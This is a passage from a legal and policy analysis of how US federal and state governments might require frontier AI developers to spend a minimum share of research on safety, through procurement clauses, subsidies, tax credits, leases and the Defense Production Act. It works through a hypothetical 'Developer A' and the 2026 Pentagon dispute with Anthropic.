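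Even with such a ground, an unfriendly official could create a shortfall by refusing to count a company's projects as safety research. The advance rulings that protect developers from honest disagreements over the definition would also help here, because the official would have to explain to a court why the agency had changed its position.

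## Requiring the floor of government contractors

A government that cannot pass a licensing law can still write the floor into its contracts, and a company that objects can stop selling to it. Suppose Developer A earns $500m of its $40bn revenue from federal agencies. It would have to close its $1.2bn shortfall to keep that business.

### Terms about the product and terms about the company

Two sample clauses show how far a purchaser's demands can reach:

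> **Testing clause.** The Contractor shall spend at least $5m of the contract price on testing how the delivered model behaves in the agency's systems.
>
> **Research-share clause.** While this contract is in force, the Contractor and its affiliates shall spend at least 10% of their AI-related development expenditures on qualifying research.

An agency could probably add the testing clause to a contract on its own authority. Federal law lets agencies restrict competition only as far as their needs require, and an agency needs a model that works. But an agency that wants a tool for summarising documents would struggle to show that it needs the research-share clause, which governs $20bn of research, nearly all of it for other customers. A prospective bidder could challenge that clause before bids were due. Purchasing rules also discourage agencies from adding unusual terms when they buy commercial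 products, unless a statute or an executive order calls for them.

The research-share clause therefore needs authority from Congress or the president. Congress could provide it by statute, as it did in 2018 when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. A president could instead order agencies to put the clause in all their AI contracts. The wording would then normally go into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the common rulebook for federal purchasing, after public comment. If the rule required contractors to certify their research share and no statute required the certification, the head of federal procurement policy would have to approve a written justification for it.

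The Pentagon has long influenced what its contractors research with their own money. It reimburses part of large defence contractors' independent research through the overheads it pays on some contracts, and since 1970 Congress has tied this reimbursement to the work's military relevance. Contractors accept the condition because they recover some of their costs. A frontier developer that sells at commercial prices gets no such reimbursement.

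### The "economy and efficiency" test

A president acting without Congress would rely on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets presidents set policies they consider necessary to carry out the Act. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. Presidents have used this power to pursue wider aims, and courts disagree about how far it goes.

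In 1978, President Carter tried to slow inflation by denying large government contracts to companies that ignored his voluntary wage and price standards. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the order in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). The court required a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, between the order and economical and efficient government purchasing. It found that link because lower prices across the economy would directly reduce what the government paid.

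In 2021, President Biden relied on the same Act to require contractors' employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19 and contractors to pay at least $15 an hour. He argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and that better-paid workers would do better work.

| Case | What the president required | Result and main reason | A 10% floor in that court |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (D.C. Circuit, 1979) | Wage and price restraint | Upheld: close link to the government's costs | Possible with good evidence |
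| *Georgia v. President* (Eleventh Circuit, 2022) | Vaccination | Blocked: a statement of purpose does not authorize so broad a mandate | Probably fails |
| *Kentucky v. Biden* (Sixth Circuit, 2023) | Vaccination | Blocked: the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing, not of its contractors' staff | Probably fails |
| *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (Tenth Circuit, 2024) | $15 minimum wage | Upheld: the president could reasonably expect better service | Possible with good evidence |
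| *Nebraska v. Su* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | $15 minimum wage | Rejected: the statement of purpose gives the president no power of its own | Probably fails |

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Bradford* in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the wage order two months later, so the disagreement remains.

### Applying the test to a 10% floor

In the D.C. or Tenth Circuit, the government would argue that safety research makes AI products more reliable, which saves agencies money. Developer A could reply that the floor raises prices. If the developer spent an extra $1.2bn and passed all of it on to customers, its prices would rise by 3%, and federal agencies would pay about $15m more a year for what they buy now. The government would need evidence that the research saves agencies at least that much, perhaps through fewer security breaches or less time spent checking the model's work.

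This argument depends partly on which research qualifies. Experiments on making current models harder to hijack could plausibly save an agency money within a few years, but research on supervising models that don't exist yet is much harder to connect to a purchase. A president could improve the order's chances by limiting it to research relevant to the kinds of product agencies buy, but this would exclude some of the long-term work that a floor is meant to fund.

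Shrinking the base would also tie the floor more closely to federal purchasing. Federal sales are 1.25% of Developer A's revenue, and 1.25% of its research budget is $250m. A 10% floor on that portion would require $25m of spending on safety research, and the company already spends more than thirty times that amount.

In the Sixth Circuit, the government would face the objection that a research budget is part of the contractor's own operations. In the Eleventh, it would have to cite something more specific than the Act's purpose, and a court might also apply the major questions doctrine. The Fifth Circuit is harder to predict because it blocked the vaccine mandate in 2022 but upheld the minimum wage in 2025. A research requirement is more like the minimum wage than the vaccine mandate, since it concerns how a company runs its business and not its employees' private medical decisions. But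 it would be broader than the wage rule because it would direct research for all of a company's customers, not only work on government contracts.

Many frontier developers are headquartered in California, so they could sue in the Ninth Circuit and cite *Nebraska v. Su*. That court also faulted the Labor Department for not considering alternatives to $15. An executive order that fixed the share at 10% would expose the officials writing the regulation to the same criticism.

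Even if an order survived in court, a president could end it. Biden ended his own vaccine mandate in 2023, before most of the litigation had finished.

### What federal AI contracts require now

Current federal AI purchasing rules mostly concern the product. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for agencies, told them in April 2025 to avoid dependence on a single supplier, protect government data and favour American AI (memorandum M-25-22). In December 2025, OMB told them to require truthful and ideologically neutral language models (memorandum M-26-04). Neither memorandum sets a minimum for safety research.

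In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, drafted an AI clause that would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and, as Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains, would have overridden the supplier's safety policies. By June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, GSA had removed both the broad licence and a ban on refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. The government could therefore use its purchasing power to weaken a company's safeguards as well as to require safety research.

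The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must report material violations within 72 hours of discovering them, give the government ways to oversee the model, and not train models on government data without permission. The clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that a contractor's back-office use of AI is generally exempt. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) summarizes the clause as covering the delivery of AI models but not their use.

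A research-share clause would fall outside these limits, but GSA could introduce one through the same procedures. It issued the AI clause as a "deviation", a departure from its standard rules. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that agencies could use the deviation before formal rulemaking. GSA can also amend many existing supply contracts at once through mass modifications. Acting this quickly would carry a legal risk, because purchasing policies that significantly affect contractors normally require public notice and comment.

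### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic, one of its suppliers, for refusing to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

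On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, but found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. Courts give the government more latitude to end or refuse a contract because of a contractor's speech. Lin held that this latitude did not apply because a permanent government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors went far beyond managing a contract.

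The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the company challenged in the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but the rest of the federal government can still buy from Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the decision could let the government use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

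The case is still pending. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

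If Lin's reasoning holds, an agency could refuse to buy from Developer A because the company rejects a lawful research-share clause, but it could not use the clause as a pretext to punish a company for campaigning against the floor. The agency should therefore base its decision on the audited spending figures and treat suppliers with the same shortfall alike.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling would probably not let the Pentagon call a developer a supply-chain risk for spending too little on safety research. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That definition can cover a developer that builds restrictions into its model, but spending too little on research does nothing to the product itself.

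### California's procurement order

States also buy AI. California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-5-26* on 30 March 2026, about a month after the federal action against Anthropic. The order gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. In these certifications, companies would "attest to and explain" their policies against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

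The order also directs California's chief information security officer to review new federal supply-chain designations. If the officer finds one improper, the state will issue guidance so that its departments can keep buying from the designated company. Officials must recommend ways to stop the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

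The order does not mention research spending, but developers could reasonably disclose it in a certificate. Developer A could state that it spends 4% of its research budget on safety and attach its auditor's report. Requiring developers to certify that they spend at least 10% would be riskier, because the order allows only certifications that are consistent with existing procurement statutes.

A state also cannot use its purchases to regulate a field that federal law occupies. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law barring state purchases from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. Wisconsin was punishing conduct unrelated to its purchases, and federal law already set the penalties. A company-wide research condition would face a similar objection if Congress displaced state rules on frontier AI.

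### Termination and debarment

The simplest sanction for breaking the research-share clause is to end the contract. The government can end most contracts when that is in its interest, but it then generally pays for work already done. If the contractor is at fault, the government can terminate for cause and may recover the extra cost of a replacement. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft of GSA's clause required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. A research-share clause would need to allow more time for the fix than most clauses do, because a company cannot sensibly spend $1.2bn on research in 30 days.

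Debarment excludes a company from new contracts across the federal executive branch, usually for up to three years. Officials can debar a contractor for wilfully or repeatedly failing to perform, but only to protect the government, not to punish the company. They must notify the company and let it respond. Lin held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by excluding Anthropic without letting it respond.

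An official who wanted to debar Developer A would have to explain why its research shortfall makes it an unreliable supplier. A false return would be a much stronger ground, because it shows that agencies cannot trust what the company tells them. An agency can ask for an exception if it has a compelling reason to keep buying from a debarred company, and an agency that depends on Developer A's model would probably have such a reason.

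### False certificates

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get paid by the government is liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Suppose Developer A uses the accounting methods described earlier to certify a 10.7% share when the true figure is 4%. If a court treated the whole $500m the government paid the company that year as the loss, the company would owe $1.5bn, more than the $1.2bn it saved.

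The actual damages would probably be much lower. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a contractor had failed to disclose conflicts of interest, and the D.C. Circuit held that a jury must consider the value of the services the government received. Some courts have awarded three times the full payment, but mostly in grant cases, where the government received no product, whereas Developer A delivered a working model. If a court valued the missing research at the $15m it would have added to federal prices, triple damages would be $45m.

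The government would also have to prove that the false statement was material, meaning it mattered to the decision to pay. Under *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), labelling a requirement a condition of payment isn't enough. If agencies knew that Developer A was at 4% and kept paying, the company would have a good defence. In January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that makes contractors agree in advance that compliance with anti-discrimination law is material to payment. A research-share clause could use the same wording, but courts would still look at how agencies behaved.

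Under *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), whether a false claim is fraud depends on what the company believed when it made the claim, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Developer A would be liable if its managers knew that tuning a product filter did not qualify but counted it anyway, though it would have a defence if they sincerely believed that it qualified. The Act also doesn't penalise a company that openly reports 4%, so the contract needs its own sanction for an honest shortfall.

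Much of the Act's enforcement comes from private whistleblowers, who can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These suits face a constitutional challenge. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that whistleblowers exercise so much government power that they must be appointed as officers of the United States. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, because a whistleblower does not hold a continuing position. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, the court sent back to the lower court two other arguments about whether private suits intrude on the president's executive power and his duty to enforce the law. If the challengers eventually win, the Justice Department could still sue, but enforcement of the floor would depend on whether the administration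 wanted it.

### Whether Developer A would rather leave

If 30% of Developer A's $500m in revenue from federal agencies is profit, the contracts are worth $150m a year to the company, an eighth of the $1.2bn it would have to spend on more safety research. Even if all $500m were profit, the company would save $700m by giving up the contracts.

This comparison overstates the cost of complying if Developer A moves money from other research, because the company gets some benefit from the safety work. If each dollar moved is worth 60 cents to the company in its new use, the real cost is $480m, still more than three times the profit. Complying would pay only if the company lost less than 12.5 cents on each dollar moved.

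| Federal revenue | Profit at 30% | Loss per dollar moved at which complying breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $500m | $150m | 12.5 cents |
| $2bn | $600m | 50 cents |
| $4bn | $1.2bn | $1 |

The example's assumptions favor the government. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200m over two years, and Anthropic offered to give up its Pentagon work over two usage restrictions. However, federal contracts may also bring a company prestige and other customers.

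A government could increase the pressure by making its other contractors buy AI only from developers that meet the floor. If those contractors spent $6bn a year with Developer A, it would stand to lose another $1.8bn of profit, and complying would clearly pay. But this rule would be harder to defend under the Procurement Act. In *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981), the Fourth Circuit refused to let the government extend its anti-discrimination rules for contractors to those contractors' insurers, because the link to federal purchasing was too weak. A rule that also covered contractors' unrelated business would resemble the boycott that Lin struck down.

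With the research-share clause alone, developers already close to 10% would probably accept it, and the rest would probably leave the federal market. A rival at 9.5% with the same $20bn research budget could comply by moving $100m to safety research, which is less than the $150m of profit it could earn by taking over Developer A's contracts. Total safety research would rise by $100m, and Developer A would stay at 4%.

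## Attaching the floor to subsidies, tax relief and public infrastructure

Developer A would rather lose $150m of profit on federal contracts than move $1.2bn into safety research. The government could instead offer a grant, loan, tax break, land, electricity or computing time in return for meeting the floor, and keep raising the offer until the company accepts. If each dollar moved into safety research is again worth 60 cents to the company, meeting the floor costs it $480m a year, so the benefit has to be worth more than that.

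Congress can make this offer under its powers to tax and spend. Different rules apply to the conditions it attaches to money for states, such as federal broadband funding.

### What the CHIPS Act required

The best American model is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39bn in subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, according to Americans for Financial Reform (2024). Some of its conditions apply far beyond the subsidized factory. Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, a recipient must agree that its whole corporate group will not significantly expand chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. The recipient also loses its entire award if it knowingly does joint research with certain foreign entities on technology that raises national security concerns.

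The Commerce Department added its own conditions. It required companies receiving more than $150m to share part of any cash flow that exceeded their projections by a set margin, according to *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023), a fact sheet from NIST, the department's standards agency. It also preferred applicants that promised to limit share buybacks for five years or to invest in American research facilities. An internal email released by Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025) lists the department's additions, including a compulsory childcare plan, separately from the statutory terms.

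An agency could use a preference of this kind to apply a safety research floor without new legislation, by giving more weight to applicants that spend at least 10% of their research budget on safety. Making this a requirement would be riskier. For loans, the CHIPS Act lets the Secretary of Commerce add any terms the Secretary considers appropriate, but its grant provisions contain no such general clause. Companies that want the money rarely sue over the terms, so terms with a weak legal basis are more likely to survive in a funding agreement than in a regulation.

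### How clawback works

Clawback is the recovery of money the government has already paid. A company that has received an award and plans a deal to expand in China must notify the Commerce Department, which has 90 days to decide whether the deal would break the award agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has abandoned the deal. If the company doesn't, the department must recover the full award unless it negotiates measures to reduce the risk.

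For late construction projects, the department instead recovers the money progressively, up to the full amount. It can waive recovery only if the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and it must notify Congress.

Progressive recovery looks fairer because a research shortfall can be large or small, but it could make falling short more profitable than complying. Suppose Developer A receives $500m a year and misses 60% of its floor. If recovery were proportional to the shortfall, it would return 60% of the award, keep $200m and avoid the $480m cost of complying. Complying would leave it only $20m better off than refusing the subsidy. The award would have to exceed $800m a year before complying was more profitable than falling short. Full recovery removes this problem, and a year to make up the shortfall would stop a small miss from costing the company the whole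 award.

### Intel's renegotiated award

Intel was the largest recipient of CHIPS Act money. It had received only about $2.2bn of its grants by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In August, the government agreed to release the money in return for shares. Intel put the stake at $8.9bn, funded by $5.7bn of unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2bn from a programme to make secure chips for the military.

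The government also gave up many of its conditions, as Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out:

| Condition on Intel's award | Who required it | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No major expansion of chipmaking in China | Congress | Kept |
| No joint research with certain foreign entities | Congress | Kept |
| No use of award money for buybacks or dividends | Congress | Kept |
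| Share of cash flow above a threshold | Commerce | Dropped |
| Payment by project milestones | Commerce, building on target dates that Congress required | Dropped |
| Workforce policies | Both | Dropped, except as required by law |

The conditions that survived were mostly those Congress had written into the statute. If the Commerce Department had added a safety research floor on its own authority, it could have traded the floor away in the same negotiation.

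An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, is challenging the deal in court. According to unsealed filings quoted in the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a Commerce official told the company not to mistake the offer for a negotiation. The official said the board could refuse, but should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate payment. The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the deal because it authorizes "transactions as may be necessary". Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that companies formally agreed to such stakes, even if they may have done so under duress.

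A developer that has planned a data centre around a promised grant would be in a similarly weak position until the money arrived. Paying early protects the company but leaves the government with clawback as its main remedy. A government that owns shares in the company also has a reason not to claw the money back. The government's Intel stake was worth $27.1bn at the start of December 2026, and recovering money from Intel would reduce that value.

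A statute could limit later bargaining with terms like these:

> (a) In each fiscal year of the award term, the recipient and its affiliates must spend at least the required percentage of their AI-related development expenditures on qualifying research.
>
> (b) If the recipient does not make up a shortfall in the following year, the Secretary must recover the full award for the year of the shortfall.
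>
> (c) The Secretary may not waive these duties or accept shares, money or services in their place.

Officials could still neglect to enforce the terms, but a company could not safely rely on a side deal, because a later administration could demand the money back.

### Paying for the research with a tax credit

ARI's tax-incentive memo proposes a 25% credit for companies that spend more on AI security research than they did the year before, but it would not require any company to do safety research. Companies that claim the credit would have to publish their findings and maintain a public policy covering matters such as risk assessment, security and incident response. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress could review whether it worked.

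A simpler credit of 20% on all qualifying research would partly reward research that Developer A already funds. The company would receive $160m for its current $0.8bn of spending even if it changed nothing. If it moved another $1.2bn into qualifying research, bringing the total to $2bn, its credit would rise to $400m. The extra research would therefore earn it only $240m, so moving the money would be worthwhile only if each dollar is worth at least 80 cents to the company in its new use.

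The wording of the credit changes this figure considerably. ARI's memo could mean that the credit covers only the increase in spending, or that any increase qualifies the whole amount:

| Credit | Extra credit for moving $1.2bn | Value per dollar moved at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of all qualifying research | $240m | 80 cents |
| 20% of all qualifying research, but only if the company meets the floor | $400m | 67 cents |
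| 25% of the increase over last year | $300m | 75 cents |
| 25% of all qualifying research, if it exceeds last year's | $500m | 58 cents |

At 60 cents, only the last version persuades Developer A. Even then, the company would have to increase its spending slightly every year to keep the credit. If the credit covers only the increase, the company gets $300m in the first year and nothing after that for staying at $2bn. It could also cut its safety research one year and collect a credit for restoring it the next. One version of the existing research credit reduces this problem by comparing a company's spending with half its average over the previous three years.

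A credit also does nothing for a company that owes no tax, and fast-growing AI developers often owe none. Congress solved this problem for chipmakers by letting them take their credit for new plants as a cash payment. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022) explains that companies receiving this credit also face restrictions similar to the ban on expanding in China. Congress can therefore attach a duty to a tax credit and recover the credit if the company breaks it.

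A floor could also be a condition of tax relief that developers already receive. American companies can deduct domestic research costs in the year they spend the money, whereas between 2022 and 2024 they had to spread the deduction over several years. Congress could keep the immediate deduction only for developers that meet the floor and return the others to the old schedule. If all of Developer A's research is domestic and it has enough profit to tax, missing the floor would cut its first-year deduction from $20bn to $2bn and, at the 21% corporate rate, raise its tax bill that year by about $3.8bn. The company would get the money back over the next five years, but at 5% interest the delay would cost it about $525m for each year's research, slightly more than the $480m cost of complying. The government would not have to pay for a new subsidy, but the condition would put no pressure on a developer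 without profits.

### Federal land and electricity

The federal government has already attached AI safety conditions to an offer of land. Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14141* (2025), which told the Defense and Energy departments to find sites they could lease for frontier AI data centres. Where the departments had the authority and considered the terms to be in the public interest, leases would require security standards for model weights. Operators would also have to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on research and on evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site. The lease terms did not require operators to devote a minimum share of their spending to safety research.

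President Trump revoked the order, including its safety conditions, on 23 July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said the order would have burdened projects with diversity and climate requirements. Its replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025), contains no similar requirement for evaluations but offers more support. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) lists loans, grants and tax incentives for data centres that, for example, cost more than $500m or need more than 100 megawatts of power. The Energy Department has since named four sites for private data centres, according to AI Law Wiki's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

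Agencies could still negotiate safety terms in individual leases. The main law on leasing military land lets officials set terms they believe will promote national defence or the public interest. That could justify requiring evaluations of models trained on the site. A company-wide floor on safety research funding would be harder to justify, because courts interpret "public interest" in light of a statute's purpose.

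Under Biden's order, companies would have paid market rent, so the main benefit was getting a suitable site sooner. Suppose a federal site lets Developer A open a data centre a year early and earn an extra $1bn. That would cover about two years of complying with the floor. If the floor applied throughout a 20-year lease, the company would probably build elsewhere. The floor should therefore last only as long as the benefit justifies, or the government should keep offering something valuable, such as reliable electricity from a federally owned utility.

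### Public computing time

Public computing time is a weaker incentive. The Energy Department gives researchers free time on its supercomputers if they publish their results, but generally charges the full cost for confidential work. These terms suit universities better than Developer A, which has its own clusters and would rather keep many of its findings secret.

The exchange could work better if developers supplied computing power to safety researchers. Biden's order required data-centre operators on federal land to plan how start-ups could buy the operators' spare computing power. A lease could similarly reserve 5% of a site's chip time for independent safety researchers. An inspector could check this against usage logs, and the developer could count the cost of the chip time towards its floor.

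### State sales-tax exemptions

More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, usually in return for investment or jobs. Virginia, for example, has generally required at least $150m of investment and 50 well-paid jobs. A state could add a safety research floor to these conditions and recover the waived tax if a company fell short.

If Developer A buys $6bn of chips in a state with a 6% sales tax, the exemption saves it $360m. Spread over the chips' four-year life, the saving is $90m a year, less than a fifth of the cost of complying with the floor. The company could also choose another state that offers the exemption without the floor. It would be more likely to accept a smaller condition, such as disclosing its safety research share.

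### How far the conditions can reach

The constitutional limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), usually called *AOSI*. Congress funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but required them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement by six votes to two. The government can decide which activities its money pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The requirement did control this, because a group that professed the government's belief when spending public money could not then take a different view on its own time.

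A floor on the whole company's research plainly goes beyond the activity that a data-centre subsidy funds. But *AOSI* limits conditions on speech, and the government has more latitude to impose conditions on other conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that withheld federal funds from entire universities if their law schools denied military recruiters equal access. It reasoned that Congress could make this access a condition of funding because it could have required the access directly without violating the First Amendment.

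Courts would probably uphold the floor on the same reasoning if they treat a research budget as conduct. If they instead decide that ordering a company to do safety research compels speech, offering a subsidy in return would not save a company-wide floor. Congress could still pay for safety research and require recipients to spend the money on it.

| Condition on a data-centre subsidy | Likely result under *AOSI* |
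|---|---|
| Spend part of the grant on safety research | Allowed, because it defines what the government is buying |
| Reserve chip time at the subsidized site for safety researchers | Allowed for the same reason |
| Spend 10% of the company's whole research budget on safety | Allowed if research spending is conduct |
| Declare publicly that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe | Struck down |

ARI's proposal falls on both sides of the line. A company that claims the credit can reasonably be asked to publish the research the credit helped fund. But the proposal would also require the company to have a public policy containing "ethical development commitments", which could cover work that receives no credit. If Congress dictated what those commitments said, a developer could compare them with the policy against prostitution.

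A cautious drafter might apply the floor only to research at the subsidized site. If Developer A did $5bn of research there, it would have to do $500m of safety research there. But it could comply by moving some of its existing $0.8bn of safety work to the site, without doing any more overall.

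## Using the Defense Production Act and emergency powers

A president may be able to order Developer A to do more safety research without a new statute or the company's consent if an existing emergency law covers the order. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders first. The original Act also let the president requisition property and cap wages and prices. Congress let those powers expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, and kept three of the seven titles.

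The Act's definition of "national defense" extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would cover research on stopping AI agents from attacking power grids, but not research on bias in hiring tools.

### What is in force in December 2026

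Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. These provisions lapsed in October 2025. Congress revived them in November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), and later extended them to 30 September, according to an updated edition (2026). Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed an extension to 2031, but the stopgap budget bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended them only to 11 December. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

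In early December, every part of the Act discussed here is in force, but most of it is due to expire within days. The White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap funding bill, which would last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). That bill could also extend the Act.

| Part of the Act | What it lets the president do | If Congress does not extend it |
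|---|---|---|
| Title I | Put defence orders first, and allocate materials, services and facilities | No new priority contracts, but existing ones continue |
| Title III | Lend, guarantee loans, buy and subsidize | No new deals, but the government still honours existing ones |
| Section 705 | Demand information from companies | Probably ends, although its own wording gives it two more years |
| Section 708 | Approve agreements between competitors | Continues, because it has no expiry date |

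The law firm Haynes Boone adds that if the Act lapses, agencies can arguably keep placing new priority orders under long-term priority contracts they signed beforehand. An agency could therefore sign a general research contract before the lapse and order individual projects later.

### Title I: priority orders and allocation

Title I gives the president two powers. The first, which Lawfare calls "queue-jumping", is to require a company to perform a government contract before its other work. Commerce Department regulations also make companies accept most such orders for things they normally supply. The government pays the usual price, and the Act protects the company from damages if other customers have to wait.

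This power requires a contract, and a safety research floor doesn't involve one because nobody orders the research, agrees a price or takes delivery. The government could create a contract by ordering $1.2bn of safety research from Developer A. If the company moved existing staff onto the work, its qualifying research would reach $2bn, or 10% of its $20bn base, but taxpayers would have paid for more than half of that research.

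Developer A might also be entitled to refuse. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, or for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A company that sells access to a chatbot and keeps its safety research in-house has a good argument under both exceptions. The argument is weaker for a developer that already does research under contract.

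The second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. It comes closer to a floor because it does not depend on a particular order. Under the Commerce regulations, officials can reserve part of a company's capacity for future defence orders, cap the amount of a resource that goes to a given use, or direct a company to take or avoid specific actions. If officials reserved 10% of the time on Developer A's $3bn-a-year cluster for government safety research, they would set aside $300m of chip time, compared with the $120m that the company's own safety team uses. The reserved chips would sit idle unless the government also placed orders.

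Before an allocation order can control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption to civilian supply. Advanced chips could plausibly qualify, but a company's research budget is not a material, so an order to spend 10% of it on safety would require a very broad reading of the law.

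Courts have given little guidance on the Act's allocation power. The law firm Jones Walker describes the power as largely untested since the Korean War, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to allocate scarce medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Title I also sets a maximum fine of only $10,000 for wilfully disobeying, which is trivial next to a $1.2bn shortfall. But an executive could go to prison for up to a year, and the government can ask a court for an injunction, which a large company would be unlikely to defy.

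### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon's February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic shows how much depends on what the government demands. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials gave the company until that Friday to accept their terms. The Pentagon had originally agreed to Anthropic's restrictions. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to extracts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

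Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legal answer turns on the exact demand. Three possible orders show the range:

- Supply the existing model to the Pentagon before other customers. This is what Title I is for.
- Supply the existing model without the contract's restrictions on its use. The product is the same, but the government is rewriting the terms of sale, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Title I allows that.
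- Retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. Anthropic would have to create a product that it doesn't sell.

A safety research floor is further from Title I than any of these because the government would receive no product. It would be deciding how the company uses its staff and chips for the company's own work. When a court enforces a priority order, it can check whether the goods arrived. To enforce an order to reallocate research, it would need a definition of qualifying research, a base for calculating the floor, and accounting rules. A dedicated statute would supply these, but the Defense Production Act does not.

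No court had to choose between the three readings, because the Pentagon went ahead with the supply-chain designation, which Wittes and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss in *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk*.

### Title III: paying for the research

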